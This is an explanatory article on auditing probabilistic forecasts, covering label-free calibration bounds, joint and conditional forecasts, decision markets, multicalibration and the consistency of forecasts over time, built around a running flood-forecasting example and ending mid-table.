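Kong and colleagues connect mutual calibration to Milgrom and Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem. Under this theorem, people who began with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since cannot profit by trading with one another. Two forecasters are mutually calibrated exactly when their forecasts could have come from two such people. For yes-or-no events, if no single payment exceeds $1, the largest profit an outside trader can guarantee is between one and two times the smallest possible sum of the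 two calibration errors.

An auditor who trusts one of the forecasters can use it to correct the other. If the weather service is calibrated, the company's forecasts are ten points too low on average, and raising 10% to 20% and 70% to 80% improves its Brier score by 0.01 regardless of which days flood. Kong and colleagues prove that a correction that never hurts and sometimes helps exists exactly when the two forecasters are not mutually calibrated. They tested this on three small language models, using each original model to correct the version trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice exam questions, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.127 to 0.035 without access to the correct answers.

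The correction depends on trusting that the reference forecaster is calibrated. The original Qwen model had a calibration error of only 0.031, but measuring that error required knowing the correct answers. If the company were calibrated and the weather service were wrong, the same correction would worsen the company's Brier score by 0.01.

### The smallest error the answers allow

Most auditors have one company's answers to several related questions. They know how often each combination of answers appears and which outcomes are logically possible, but not which outcomes happened. Many patterns of outcomes fit what they know, and the company's calibration error depends on which one occurred. An auditor can therefore prove only that the error is at least the smallest value these patterns allow.

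*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) shows how to calculate the smallest possible calibration error before any outcome is known. It equals the highest average profit that a bettor can guarantee by trading bets at prices set by the company's probabilities, assuming every day that the outcome will be the worst one for the bets placed. Unlike a Dutch book, the bets may lose money on some days as long as they make a profit on average.

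The calibration error must be at least as large as the average profit a bettor can guarantee, because the bettor will make at least that profit and can't make more than the average gap between price and frequency. Conversely, if no bettor can guarantee more than a certain profit, some pattern of outcomes has a calibration error no larger than that profit. This follows from the same kind of minimax argument as de Finetti's theorem.

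What the bettor may look at before choosing a stake determines which kind of calibration the profit tests.

| Version | What it compares | What the stake on a question may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average answer to a question with the event's overall frequency | Nothing, so it is the same every day |
| Marginal | Each stated probability with the frequency on days when the company stated it | That question's own price |
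| Joint | Each answer with the frequency on days when the company gave the same full set of answers | The prices of all the questions |

The marginal version is ordinary calibration, averaged over the questions. A bettor with more information can do at least as well, so the bound never decreases from the mean version to the marginal to the joint. But a larger joint bound refutes a stricter claim, joint calibration, which the company may never have made.

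Kato separates the three with an example that readers can check by hand. Suppose the company gives each of the four pairs of answers below on a quarter of the days, and the bettor may buy or sell up to half a ticket on each question.

| "Alder floods" | "Alder stays dry" | Guaranteed profit, seeing each question's own price | Guaranteed profit, seeing both prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 25 cents |
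| 100% | 50% | 0 | 25 cents |
| 0% | 75% | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| 100% | 25% | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Average | | 6.25 cents (1/16) | 18.75 cents (3/16) |

The answers to both questions average 50%, which is coherent, so a bettor with fixed stakes can't guarantee a profit and the mean bound is zero.

A bettor who sees both prices buys both tickets when they cost less than a dollar together and sells both when they cost more. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor's gain per ticket is always half the difference between a dollar and the combined price. That gives the joint bound of 3/16.

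The marginal bettor must choose the stake on the dry ticket from its price alone. When that price is 50 cents, the flood ticket may cost nothing or a dollar, and a dry bet that gains in one case loses as much in the other, so the bettor doesn't bet. When the dry ticket costs 75 cents, the flood ticket is always free, and when the dry ticket costs 25 cents, the flood ticket always costs a dollar, so the bettor can trade safely on those days. The average profit is 1/16.

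No auditor can prove a marginal error larger than 1/16, because one pattern of outcomes gives exactly that. Suppose Alder floods on exactly the days when the company says 100%. The flood answers are then perfectly calibrated, and so are the 50% dry answers, since Alder stays dry on half of those days. The 75% and 25% dry answers are each off by 25 points, and they make up a quarter of all the answers.

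An auditor who reported the average distance from coherence, 3/16, as the company's calibration error would be claiming three times what the answers prove.

### What stays hidden without outcomes

Incoherent answers can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, as with the company's impossible figures for "Alder or Birch". The first two pairs in the table give a simpler example. If the company gives only those pairs, each on half of the days, and Alder floods exactly when the flood answer is 100%, every answer matches its observed frequency, although one pair adds up to 50% and the other to 150%. The contradictions that auditors find in language models therefore don't refute a claim of calibration unless the average answers also contradict each other, as in the example with 80% for both questions.

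But coherent answers can be badly wrong. Suppose the company gives Alder a 30% chance of flooding and a 70% chance of staying dry on half of the days and reverses the figures on the rest, while Alder floods half the time whatever the company says. Every answer is off by 20 points, yet all three bounds are zero. A company can deliberately bring the bounds to zero by moving its answers to the nearest coherent set before publishing them. Kato shows that this can increase the marginal calibration error while removing all the evidence of it.

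Before any outcome is known, an outsider can't show that a company's forecasts on a single question are miscalibrated unless the answer is logically certain. Whatever probabilities the company gives for Alder, each day's flood could be a random draw with exactly the stated chance, and the forecasts would then be calibrated. The same holds for the company's 50 separate town forecasts, because they can't contradict one another.

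Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that, without outcomes, any estimate of one forecaster's calibration error can be wrong by 0.5 or more. Suppose a forecaster always says 0%. The error is 0 if the event never happens and 1 if it always happens. The auditor sees the same forecasts in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. If a company always says 30%, the error could be anything from 0 to 0.7, so even the safest estimate, 0.35, could be wrong by 0.35.

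Wang applies the result to language models that judge other models' answers without knowing the correct ones, and to checks of whether a model repeats its answers. Neither method can measure calibration in the worst case, however capable the judge is or however often the auditor repeats the question. A judge that knows a lot about rivers may still give a useful estimate, but that estimate depends on the judge's knowledge being right, which the auditor can't check from the forecasts.

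Even when the answers prove an error, they don't show which answer is wrong. If the company gives an 80% chance that Alder floods and an 80% chance that it stays dry, Alder might flood on 80% of days, in which case the flood answers are perfect and the dry answers are off by 60 points. If it instead floods on 20% of days, all the error is in the flood answers. The auditor can conclude only that at least one of the two is off by 30 points or more. Asking more related questions doesn't help, because Kato proves that for any chosen question, some pattern of outcomes makes its answers calibrated and puts all the error in the others. A customer who uses only the flood forecasts therefore learns that the company's system makes errors, but can't tell whether the flood forecasts are wrong.

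The marginal bound can also jump when the answers barely change. In the example where the dry answer is always 50%, suppose the company instead says 49.9% on days with a 0% flood answer and 50.1% on days with a 100% flood answer. Each dry answer now appears on only one kind of day, so to be calibrated it must match how often those days stay dry. On days with a 0% flood answer, calibration of the flood answer requires every day to stay dry, but calibration of the dry answer requires only about half of them to. The smallest possible error jumps from 0 to just over 0.25. Rounding the answers to whole percentages brings it back to 0.

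Ordinary calibration error makes the same kind of jump when outcomes are known. Smooth calibration error avoids this by limiting how quickly its weights may change, and Kato similarly limits how quickly the bettor's stake may change with the price. Small changes in the answers then change the bound only slightly. The new bound is positive whenever the exact marginal bound is, but it can be much smaller. If the stake may change no faster than the price, the bound in the example is 0.00025, which an auditor would need an enormous number of answers to detect. Kato proves that any bound that changes smoothly with the answers must sometimes fall this far short of the exact one.

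### Seven bounds on real models

Kato tested the method on four models that assign texts to categories. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text. Eikos-4B is an open model of the same type, Qwen3.5-4B is the general language model it is based on, and DeBERTa is an older kind of classifier. The models sorted news articles into four topics and encyclopedia entries into fourteen.

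For each news article, Kato asked for the probability of every topic in one multiple-choice question. Kato then asked separately, for each topic, whether the article was about that topic and whether it was about something else. This gave 12 probabilities per article. Each encyclopedia entry had 47, including some for groups of categories. The calibration error gave equal weight to each type of question, of which there were three for news articles and four for encyclopedia entries.

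A program chose its stakes on each text before looking at the answers, using only the earlier texts. It recorded the worst-case profit and turned the running results into a lower bound that an auditor can read at any time. The method uses the same kind of betting capital as the sequential tests of calibration. Kato fixed the settings after a trial on 200 texts from each collection and filed them with a research registry before collecting the main data. The filing stayed sealed until the paper appeared. Jev narrowly missed the criterion for continuing with the encyclopedia entries, which left seven combinations of model and collection.

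All seven lower bounds were positive, and each became so after between 170 and 1,580 texts. With 95% confidence, all seven bounds hold at once. The method did not use the texts' correct categories, but both collections include them, so Kato could also estimate the calibration errors in the usual way, with 15 bins.

| Model and texts | Lower bound without outcomes | Estimate using the correct categories |
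|---|---|---|
| Jev, news | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| DeBERTa, news | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Eikos, news | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.5, news | 0.185 | 0.217 |
| DeBERTa, encyclopedia | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Eikos, encyclopedia | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5, encyclopedia | 0.194 | 0.215 |

The bounds reached between about half and nine tenths of the estimated errors, which is a large share given that they were computed without any correct answers. The result for Jev is the most relevant to a customer, because its documentation calls it calibrated. Across the 12 probabilities it gives for each news article, its calibration error averages at least 2.9 points. The documentation also warned users not to expect separate answers to obey the rules of arithmetic and gave an example in which the probabilities for a question and its opposite added up to 119%. That warning was compatible with the claim of calibration, but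 the bound refutes the claim for this set of questions.

Kato also ran a simpler bettor with fixed stakes, which can exploit only errors in the average answers, and it found nearly as much error. It ended with a slightly higher bound in five of the seven cases, probably because it had less to learn, and a lower one only for DeBERTa on the news. For most of these models, an auditor could have found the bulk of the provable error by averaging the answers to each question and checking whether the averages were coherent.

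The study suited the method better than flood forecasting would, because Kato assumes that the texts are independent draws from one source, and floods cluster by storm and season. He also assumes that every text belongs to exactly one listed category. If an auditor gets the logic wrong, the method can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. In one simulation, the auditor overlooked one of three possible outcomes, and the method gave a bound of 0.2 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

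In another simulation, the forecaster's answers stayed the same while the outcomes changed. The true error went from 0.31 to 0.25 and then to 0.45, but the largest error that could be proved from the answers stayed at 0.24. If an upstream dam opened and the flood company kept issuing the same numbers, this audit would not detect any change in the error. A rise in the provable error doesn't show that the forecasts are getting worse either, because the true error can fall at the same time.

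### When other knowledge replaces the outcomes

In one well-studied setting, auditors can fully assess calibration without outcomes. Scientists often test thousands of hypotheses at once, such as whether each of many genes is linked to a disease. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Nobody ever reveals which effects are real, so a score that gives the probability of no effect can't be checked against outcomes. Auditors can still assess its calibration because they know that when there is no real effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

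Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 tests concern effects that don't exist. About 80 of those 8,000 should have p-values between 0.01 and 0.02, because p-values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 when there is no effect. If 400 of the 10,000 p-values fall in that range, about 20% of those 400 results are false. A score that gives each of the 400 a 2% chance of being false is therefore miscalibrated, even though nobody knows which ones are false.

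Wadekar and Soloff (2026), in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They sort the p-values and multiply the gap between each one and the next smallest by the estimated number of non-existent effects. The result is a substitute for the missing outcome. Each substitute is very noisy, but the average over many neighbouring tests approaches the true share of non-existent effects among them. An auditor can then draw a reliability diagram as if the outcomes were known.

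Wadekar and Soloff applied the method to about 27,000 test results published between 2011 and 2014 in 18 psychology and neuroscience journals. The p-values were severely miscalibrated when read as probabilities that an effect does not exist. So were q-values, a popular alternative based on the expected share of false findings among results at least as strong. A score they fitted on part of the data was close to calibrated on the rest.

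The conclusion depends on the assumption about p-values, which published research may violate. When researchers try several analyses until one gives a p-value below 0.05, more non-existent effects end up with low p-values, and journals that prefer significant results leave out many non-significant ones. The method would then underestimate how many of the significant findings are false. It also needs an estimate of the overall share of non-existent effects, and any error in that estimate affects every point on the diagram.

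The equivalent for the flood company would be to know in advance how its forecasts are distributed on days when Alder stays dry. An auditor can't derive that distribution from the laws of probability and could learn it only by recording which days were dry.

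## Conditional and joint forecasts

A company's forecasts for Alder and for Birch can each be perfectly calibrated and still leave a customer with no idea how often the two towns flood together. Suppose the company gives each town a 10% chance of flooding tomorrow. If the floods are independent, both towns flood with probability 1%. If the same storms always flood both, the figure is 10%. If engineers always save one town by diverting the water to the other, it is zero. For any two events A and B, the separate forecasts confine the joint forecast, the probability that both happen, only to a range known as the Fréchet bounds:

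max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for each town that floods. It expects to pay $200,000 for Alder and Birch whatever their joint probability, so the separate forecasts are enough to set its premiums. Its reserves also depend on how likely the towns are to flood together. If each of 50 towns has a 10% chance of flooding, the insurer expects five floods. If the floods are independent, more than 12 towns flood on about one such day in 1,000, so reserves of $12 million would nearly always cover the claims. If the towns always flood together, the insurer owes $50 million on one such day in ten.

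Joint forecasts also matter to anyone who makes the same choice repeatedly. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, but two tosses of the trick coin always match. Someone who has ten tosses and wants as many heads as possible should start with the trick coin, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one. That gives 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 from using either coin for all ten tosses.

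### What the outcomes reveal

Anyone who reads the gauges can learn when each town floods. The table covers 1,000 days on which the company gave each town a 10% chance of flooding.

| What happened | Days expected if the towns were independent | Days observed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither town flooded | 810 | 860 |
| Only Alder flooded | 90 | 40 |
| Only Birch flooded | 90 | 40 |
| Both flooded | 10 | 60 |

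Each town flooded on 100 days, so the separate forecasts look perfect. The towns flooded together six times as often as they would if their floods were independent. The company never stated a joint probability, so the record doesn't show whether it got this wrong. Its model may have had the right figure or may have treated the towns as unrelated.

If the company had published a 1% chance that both towns flood, the auditor could refute it quickly by betting on the four combinations of flood and no flood in the two towns. Each day, the auditor's capital is multiplied by the auditor's probability for what happened, divided by the company's. An auditor whose probabilities matched the true frequencies would typically reach 20 times the starting capital after about 32 days with this forecast. The earlier test, which looked for a 10% forecast that should have been 15%, took about 245 days.

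The company can't publish a probability for each of the 10^15 combinations of 50 towns, but it can summarise them. *TAPES* (2026) describes a suitable form and uses it to train a model on records of transactions. The flood company would list a few kinds of day, give each a probability, and state every town's chance of flooding on each kind of day, treating the towns as independent of one another on any given kind of day. If 20% of days are stormy, each town floods on half of those, and no town floods on other days, then each town's overall chance is 10% and the chance that both Alder and Birch flood is 5%. With five kinds of day, the company would publish 255 numbers.

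### Testing joint predictions

Osband and colleagues tested how well machine-learning methods make joint predictions. They generated thousands of artificial classification problems from random neural networks, so they knew the true probabilities. They scored each method by the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of the outcomes and the probability the method assigned to them, so a perfect method scores zero. The table shows four of the seven methods.

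| Method | Loss on one prediction | Loss on ten predictions together |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| A group of networks trained separately | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| The same kind of group, with a fixed random function added to each network | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling many networks that fit the data | 0.122 | 0.947 |

One network treats the ten cases as independent, so its loss on all of them is about ten times its loss on one. The two best methods do much better on the joint task, but an auditor who scored only single predictions could hardly have distinguished them from the rest. Osband and colleagues also had the methods make repeated choices and learn from the results. Success at this correlated closely with the joint scores but not significantly with the single ones, which supports the theoretical argument in *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021). A follow-up, *Evaluating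 High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), found the same pattern on real datasets. These experiments used small models, but joint questions are also a problem for current language models, whose answers were more contradictory when Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks at once.

The choice of score can decide which system looks better. *MLCBART* (2026) compares methods that attach several labels to each case. Methods that predict each label separately generally did better when the score counted wrong labels, while joint methods suit a score that counts only cases with every label right. A company that advertises its accuracy town by town therefore gives customers no evidence of how well it forecasts storms that hit several towns. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of methods for predicting how people move, warns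 that scoring each person's path separately can hide predictions that don't fit together.

Some joint scores are also barely affected by dependence between measures. *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) compares two forecasts of several measures of a person's economic behaviour. The forecasts are identical for each measure taken alone, but one draws the errors together, as they occurred in real people, and the other draws them independently. Drawing the errors together improved the energy score, which is based on the distance between simulated and actual sets of results, by only about 2%. It improved the variogram score, which is based on the differences between measures, by about 32%. But a crude forecast that gave everyone the same distribution did just as well on the variogram score and clearly worse on the energy score, so an auditor should use both.

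### Rules that link the forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Two rules link such forecasts to ordinary ones, and Paleka and colleagues included both among their consistency checks. The product rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and the rule of total probability is

P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A).

Suppose the flood company gives a 20% chance that the upstream dam's operator will open it tomorrow. It gives Alder a 60% chance of flooding if the dam opens and 10% if it stays shut. Alder's overall chance must then be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. If the company publishes 35% instead, the auditor can tell at once that its forecasts are inconsistent. If the company had kept its dam forecast private, the auditor couldn't have ruled out the 35%, because it would be consistent with a 50% chance of the dam opening.

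Before accusing a company, the auditor should ask whether it averages several models, since an average of coherent forecasts can break the product rule. Suppose one model gives the dam a 10% chance of opening and Alder a 20% chance of flooding if it does, for a joint probability of 2%. Another model gives 50% and 80%, for a joint probability of 40%. The averages are 30% for the dam opening, 50% for a flood if it opens and 21% for both, but 30% of 50% is only 15%. The company can avoid the contradiction by dividing the average joint forecast by the average forecast for the dam, which gives a 70% chance of a flood if the dam opens, instead of 50%.

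### Called-off bets

De Finetti explained a conditional forecast as the price of a bet that is called off if the condition fails. A ticket on "Alder floods if the dam opens" costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the dam opens and Alder floods. If the dam stays shut, the seller refunds the 60 cents. Prediction markets sell such contracts.

A bettor can make the same bet with ordinary tickets by buying one ticket on "the dam opens and Alder floods" and selling 0.6 of a ticket on "the dam opens". The pair pays the bettor 40 cents if both events happen, costs 60 cents if the dam opens without a flood, and pays nothing if the dam stays shut. These are the same gains and losses as on the called-off ticket, so the pair should cost nothing to set up. The ticket on both events must therefore cost 0.6 × 20 = 12 cents, as the product rule requires.

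The published 35% gives the bettor a sure profit. The bettor sells an ordinary flood ticket for 35 cents and buys two called-off flood tickets, one for each position of the dam, so any flood payouts cancel. The bettor also buys half a ticket on the dam opening, for 10 cents. If the dam opens, the bettor receives 35 + 50 cents and pays 60 + 10. If it stays shut, the bettor receives 35 cents and pays 10 + 10. The profit is 15 cents either way, which is the gap between the published 35% and the 20% implied by the other forecasts.

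### Why conditional forecasts are hard to score

The refund also means that most conditional forecasts are never tested. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which forecasters answer one question twice, once for each outcome of another question. In its example, forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below a market value of $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. Metaculus scores only the answer whose condition came true. It also points out that two forecasters can agree on the probability of each event and still disagree about how the events are related.

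If the dam opens on 20% of days, the auditor can test the company's "if it opens" forecasts on about 73 days a year. If it opens on 1% of days, collecting the 315 forecasts needed for the earlier calibration test would take about 86 years. If it never opens, the auditor can't test these forecasts, whatever numbers the company publishes.

Forecasts about rare disasters are even harder to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. Even after models reached them, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to reject the 1.5% forecast at the 5% significance level. An auditor can still check whether the two forecasts are consistent. If 0.3% is the overall risk for a given year, a coherent forecaster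 can't put the chance that models have those capabilities that year above 20%. If 0.3% is the risk without those capabilities, the two forecasts can't conflict.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked eight forecasters, nearly all of them superforecasters, how the answers to various questions would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. By this measure, questions developed from expert interviews and due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. But the measure comes entirely from the forecasters' own conditional forecasts, so it doesn't show that their beliefs are right. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the questions start to resolve in 2030, whether the forecasters change their minds as they predicted.

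### When the forecast decides which condition occurs

Suppose the dam operator must release water through a north or a south channel, and asks the flood company for the risk to Alder in each case. The operator takes the channel with the lower forecast risk and scores the company on that forecast alone, because nobody learns what would have happened with the other channel. If the true risks are 40% for the north and 95% for the south, an honest company sends the operator north and expects a Brier score of 0.24. If the company falsely says 100% for the north and still says 95% for the south, the operator goes south. Alder then has a 95% risk of flooding, but the company's expected Brier score is about 0.05, which is lower and so better.

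A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honesty when the decision maker can test only one of several conditional forecasts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes this point in general terms. Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 how to restore the incentive in markets whose prices guide the decision. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), their theorem requires the decision maker to choose at random and give every option some chance. An operator choosing between channels for releasing water would therefore sometimes have to use the one it believes is worse. The operator can make this rare, but a score for an option with a 1% chance has to count 100 times as much, so the forecasting company's payment would depend heavily on luck.

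Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose scoring forecasters against a substitute for the outcome instead. The decision maker asks forecasters to predict what its own private evidence about the options shows, and can then always take the best option. In simulations, forecasters trained this way did about as well as a model with access to everyone's information. For the operator, the evidence might be its own survey of the channels. The survey has to be informative about floods, and the company must not see it before it forecasts.

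### A conditional probability is not an effect

The company forecasts a 60% chance of a flood if the dam opens and 10% if it stays shut. Operators open dams when the river is already high, and the high river may cause most of the floods. The forecasts can therefore be perfectly calibrated even if opening the dam makes no difference. An insurer can use them as they stand, but residents who rely on them to campaign for keeping the dam shut would be misreading them.

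In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues against futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by comparing prices in conditional markets. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy tickets that pay $1 if their coin lands heads. The organiser tosses the coin with the higher price and refunds tickets on the other. If traders might discover which way B lands before the market closes, a ticket on B is worth more than 59 cents, because its price rises and it pays out if B always lands heads, but its price falls and the ticket is refunded if B always lands tails.

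A user of the prediction market Manifold ran the experiment and revealed B's nature 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of B rose to about 90%. That price was reasonable as a conditional forecast, since B would nearly always land heads when the organiser chose to toss it, but it was 31 points too high as an estimate of the chance of heads if someone simply tossed B.

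In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices are biased in this case. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. His remedies are to announce the decision time just before deciding, to let people with inside information trade, or to decide at random. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as an option. The Manifold article calls the coin market artificial and describes another contest in which traders used conditional markets to choose moves in rock paper scissors and beat a single opponent 4–3. That result is weak evidence because random moves would win such a match half the time.

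Scoring conditional forecasts can't show whether opening the dam causes floods, because the auditor sees only days when the operator chose to open it. Testing the effect would require the operator to open the dam on randomly chosen days, or the auditor to know everything that influenced the operator's choice.

### Calibration within groups

An auditor can also condition on circumstances that were known when the company made its forecast. Suppose the company gives Alder a 20% chance of flooding every day, and Alder floods on 20% of days. If it floods on 10% of days in the summer half of the year and 30% in the winter half, the company is calibrated overall but wrong by ten points all year. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter standard in 2018, called multicalibration. It requires that for every group g on a chosen list, and every stated probability p,

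P(Y = 1 | forecast = p, case in g) = p,

up to a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, so one forecast might count under "winter", "Alder" and "after heavy snow".

The method searches the list for a group whose outcomes don't match a stated probability, shifts those forecasts to the observed frequency, and repeats. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of forecasts it affects times the square of the shift, so the process must end. In the example, lowering the summer forecasts and raising the winter ones each lowers the score by 0.005.

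An outsider can find the seasonal fault because the record contains dates. To find a fault on days when an employee adjusted the number, or the earlier one after heavy snow, the outsider needs to know the circumstances of each forecast. The outsider must group forecasts using only information the company had when it made them. If the outsider instead groups days by what happened later, such as days when Birch flooded, even a perfect forecaster will seem to have underestimated the risk to Alder on those days.

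Checking many groups leaves few forecasts in each. Fifty towns, four seasons and ten bins make 2,000 combinations, each containing about nine of the year's 18,250 forecasts on average. Testing every combination at the 5% level would produce about 100 false alarms even if the company's forecasts were calibrated in all of them. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes 315 forecasts at that level, but roughly 1,000 per combination at a level strict enough to keep the risk of any false alarm to 5%. The auditor does better to choose a few groups in advance. A fault in one of them doesn't refute a company's claim to be calibrated overall.

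### Forecasts that show their parts

Some forecasters publish a probability along with the circumstances behind it. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a system that makes a language model do this. The model calculates a base probability with a standard quantitative method, such as a formula for stock prices. It then lists factors that the method leaves out and gives each a multiplier. The system converts the base probability to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds by every multiplier, and converts the result back to a probability.

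Suppose the flood company used this method for Alder. A base probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. If the dam opens, a multiplier of 6 raises the odds to 1.5, a probability of 60%. If it stays shut, a multiplier of 4/9 lowers them to 0.11, a probability of 10%. These match the company's earlier conditional forecasts, and they average 20% if the dam opens on a fifth of days. If the company applied the multiplier of 6 but left the forecast at 20% when the dam stayed shut, its forecasts would average 28%, which contradicts the base probability. An auditor can find this error without outcome data, provided the company publishes its multipliers every day.

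Combining the multipliers is also valid only if the factors are independent of one another given the outcome. If rain and a high river each have a multiplier of 3, together they raise a base probability of 10% to 50%. If the river is high only because of the rain, the right answer is 25%. AuditForecast therefore has the model merge or drop overlapping factors. In a test on 37 events, too few to measure the effect reliably, skipping this step worsened the Brier score from 0.076 to 0.082.

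Publishing the parts did not make the forecasts less accurate. On Polymarket questions, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.123 with AuditForecast and 0.134 when it searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. The market price scored 0.149. On Kalshi questions, GPT-5.4 again beat the market, but two weaker models with AuditForecast did not.

Cao and colleagues then examined the components of GPT-5.4's stock price forecasts. About 92% of the base probabilities used the same type of formula, but with different estimates of how much the stock would move. A language model reconstructed what happened after each forecast and judged the factors GPT-5.4 had listed. It rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and 66% as having the right size, and found that the forecasts included 74% of the factors GPT-5.4 could have known about. Factors were overstated much more often than understated.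 For stock forecasts resolving on 22 April 2026, GPT-5.4 listed the news of an Iran ceasefire only about half the time, although that news drove much of the market's rise.

These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the judge knew the result. A multiplier of 1.5 towards a rise can be right even if the stock then falls. A fairer test would group all forecasts that used the same multiplier for the same factor and check whether the resulting probabilities were calibrated against the outcomes.

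Anyone can recompute the final probability from the published parts. However, a company could decide on 60% first and then choose a base probability and multipliers that produce it, and the recomputation would still succeed.

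## Changes over time: whether successive forecasts are consistent

Each morning's list from the flood company covers the next five days, so subscribers can follow Alder's chance of flooding on Friday through five forecasts, from Sunday to Thursday. If these forecasts are time-consistent, the company will often revise its number, but it can't expect to revise it in a particular direction.

### Why the average revision is zero

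Let Y be 1 if Alder floods on Friday and 0 if it doesn't. Monday's forecast is the expected value of Y given what the company knows on Monday, written E[Y | Monday]. Tuesday's forecast is E[Y | Tuesday]. On Monday, the company's average over all the forecasts it might give on Tuesday is

E[ E[Y | Tuesday] | Monday ] = E[Y | Monday].

The company's current estimate equals the average of the estimates it might reach after learning more, weighted by their probabilities. This is the tower property of conditional expectation, and it makes the company's forecasts a martingale.

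Suppose the company thinks on Monday that there is a 25% chance of heavy rain on Tuesday. If it rains heavily, the company will raise its Friday forecast to 75%, and otherwise it will lower the forecast to 15%. The average is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15% = 30%, so the Friday forecast it gives on Monday must be 30%. The forecast is three times as likely to fall as to rise, which balances because a fall would be 15 points and a rise would be 45.

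The averages here use the company's own probabilities. An outsider sees only the weather that occurs, which may not follow those probabilities.

### The dispute over the 2016 election forecasts

In the last five months of the 2016 American presidential campaign, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's estimates of Hillary Clinton's chance of winning ranged from 55% to 85%. Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, argued that forecasts this unstable break the rules of option pricing. Like de Finetti, he treats a forecast as a price at which anyone can buy or sell. If the price swings too much, a trader can profit by buying from the forecaster when it is low and selling back when it is high.

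Taleb also relies on a rule from options trading. The more uncertain the final vote, the closer the price should stay to 50% and the less it should move. In his model, when uncertainty is high, a candidate expected to get 53% of the vote can't have a 98% chance of winning.

Clayton (2019), in *Election predictions are arbitrage-free*, accepts that forecasts should be martingales but points out that this requires no special model of the vote. By the derivation above, anyone who updates by the rules of conditional probability produces a martingale. Someone with different beliefs may expect to profit by trading with the forecaster, but only by taking a risk. A trader who buys at 55 cents, expecting to sell at 85, earns the 30 cents only if the price does rise. A riskless profit would require one of them to give probability zero to something the other considers possible.

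Clayton also shows that Taleb's trading rule is only half true. For a given lead in the polls, more volatile opinion does bring the chance of winning closer to 50%, but it also produces larger leads during the campaign, and the two effects cancel.

In one example, a race starts level and the lead then moves up or down at random every day. Halfway through, the lead is typically as large as the movement still to come. The chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the lead to the typical size of the remaining movement, and that ratio follows a standard bell curve. The chance of winning is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, however large the daily moves are. A perfectly consistent forecaster who began at 50% has a 50% chance of being either below 25% or above 75% at the halfway point.

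Clayton's example shows that wide swings don't prove an error, but FiveThirtyEight's forecasts could still have been wrong. If the site underestimated how much the polls would still move, its probabilities were too far from 50% and would have tended to drift back toward it. An auditor would need data from many races to check for this drift.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test for excessive swings in a forecast. Someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be growing more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current forecast. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever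 kind of news arrives.

In their example of two coin tosses, the average movement equals the initial uncertainty. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16.

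The table applies the measure to a week in which the company's Friday forecast for Alder goes from 50% to 80% to 40%, and Alder then floods.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
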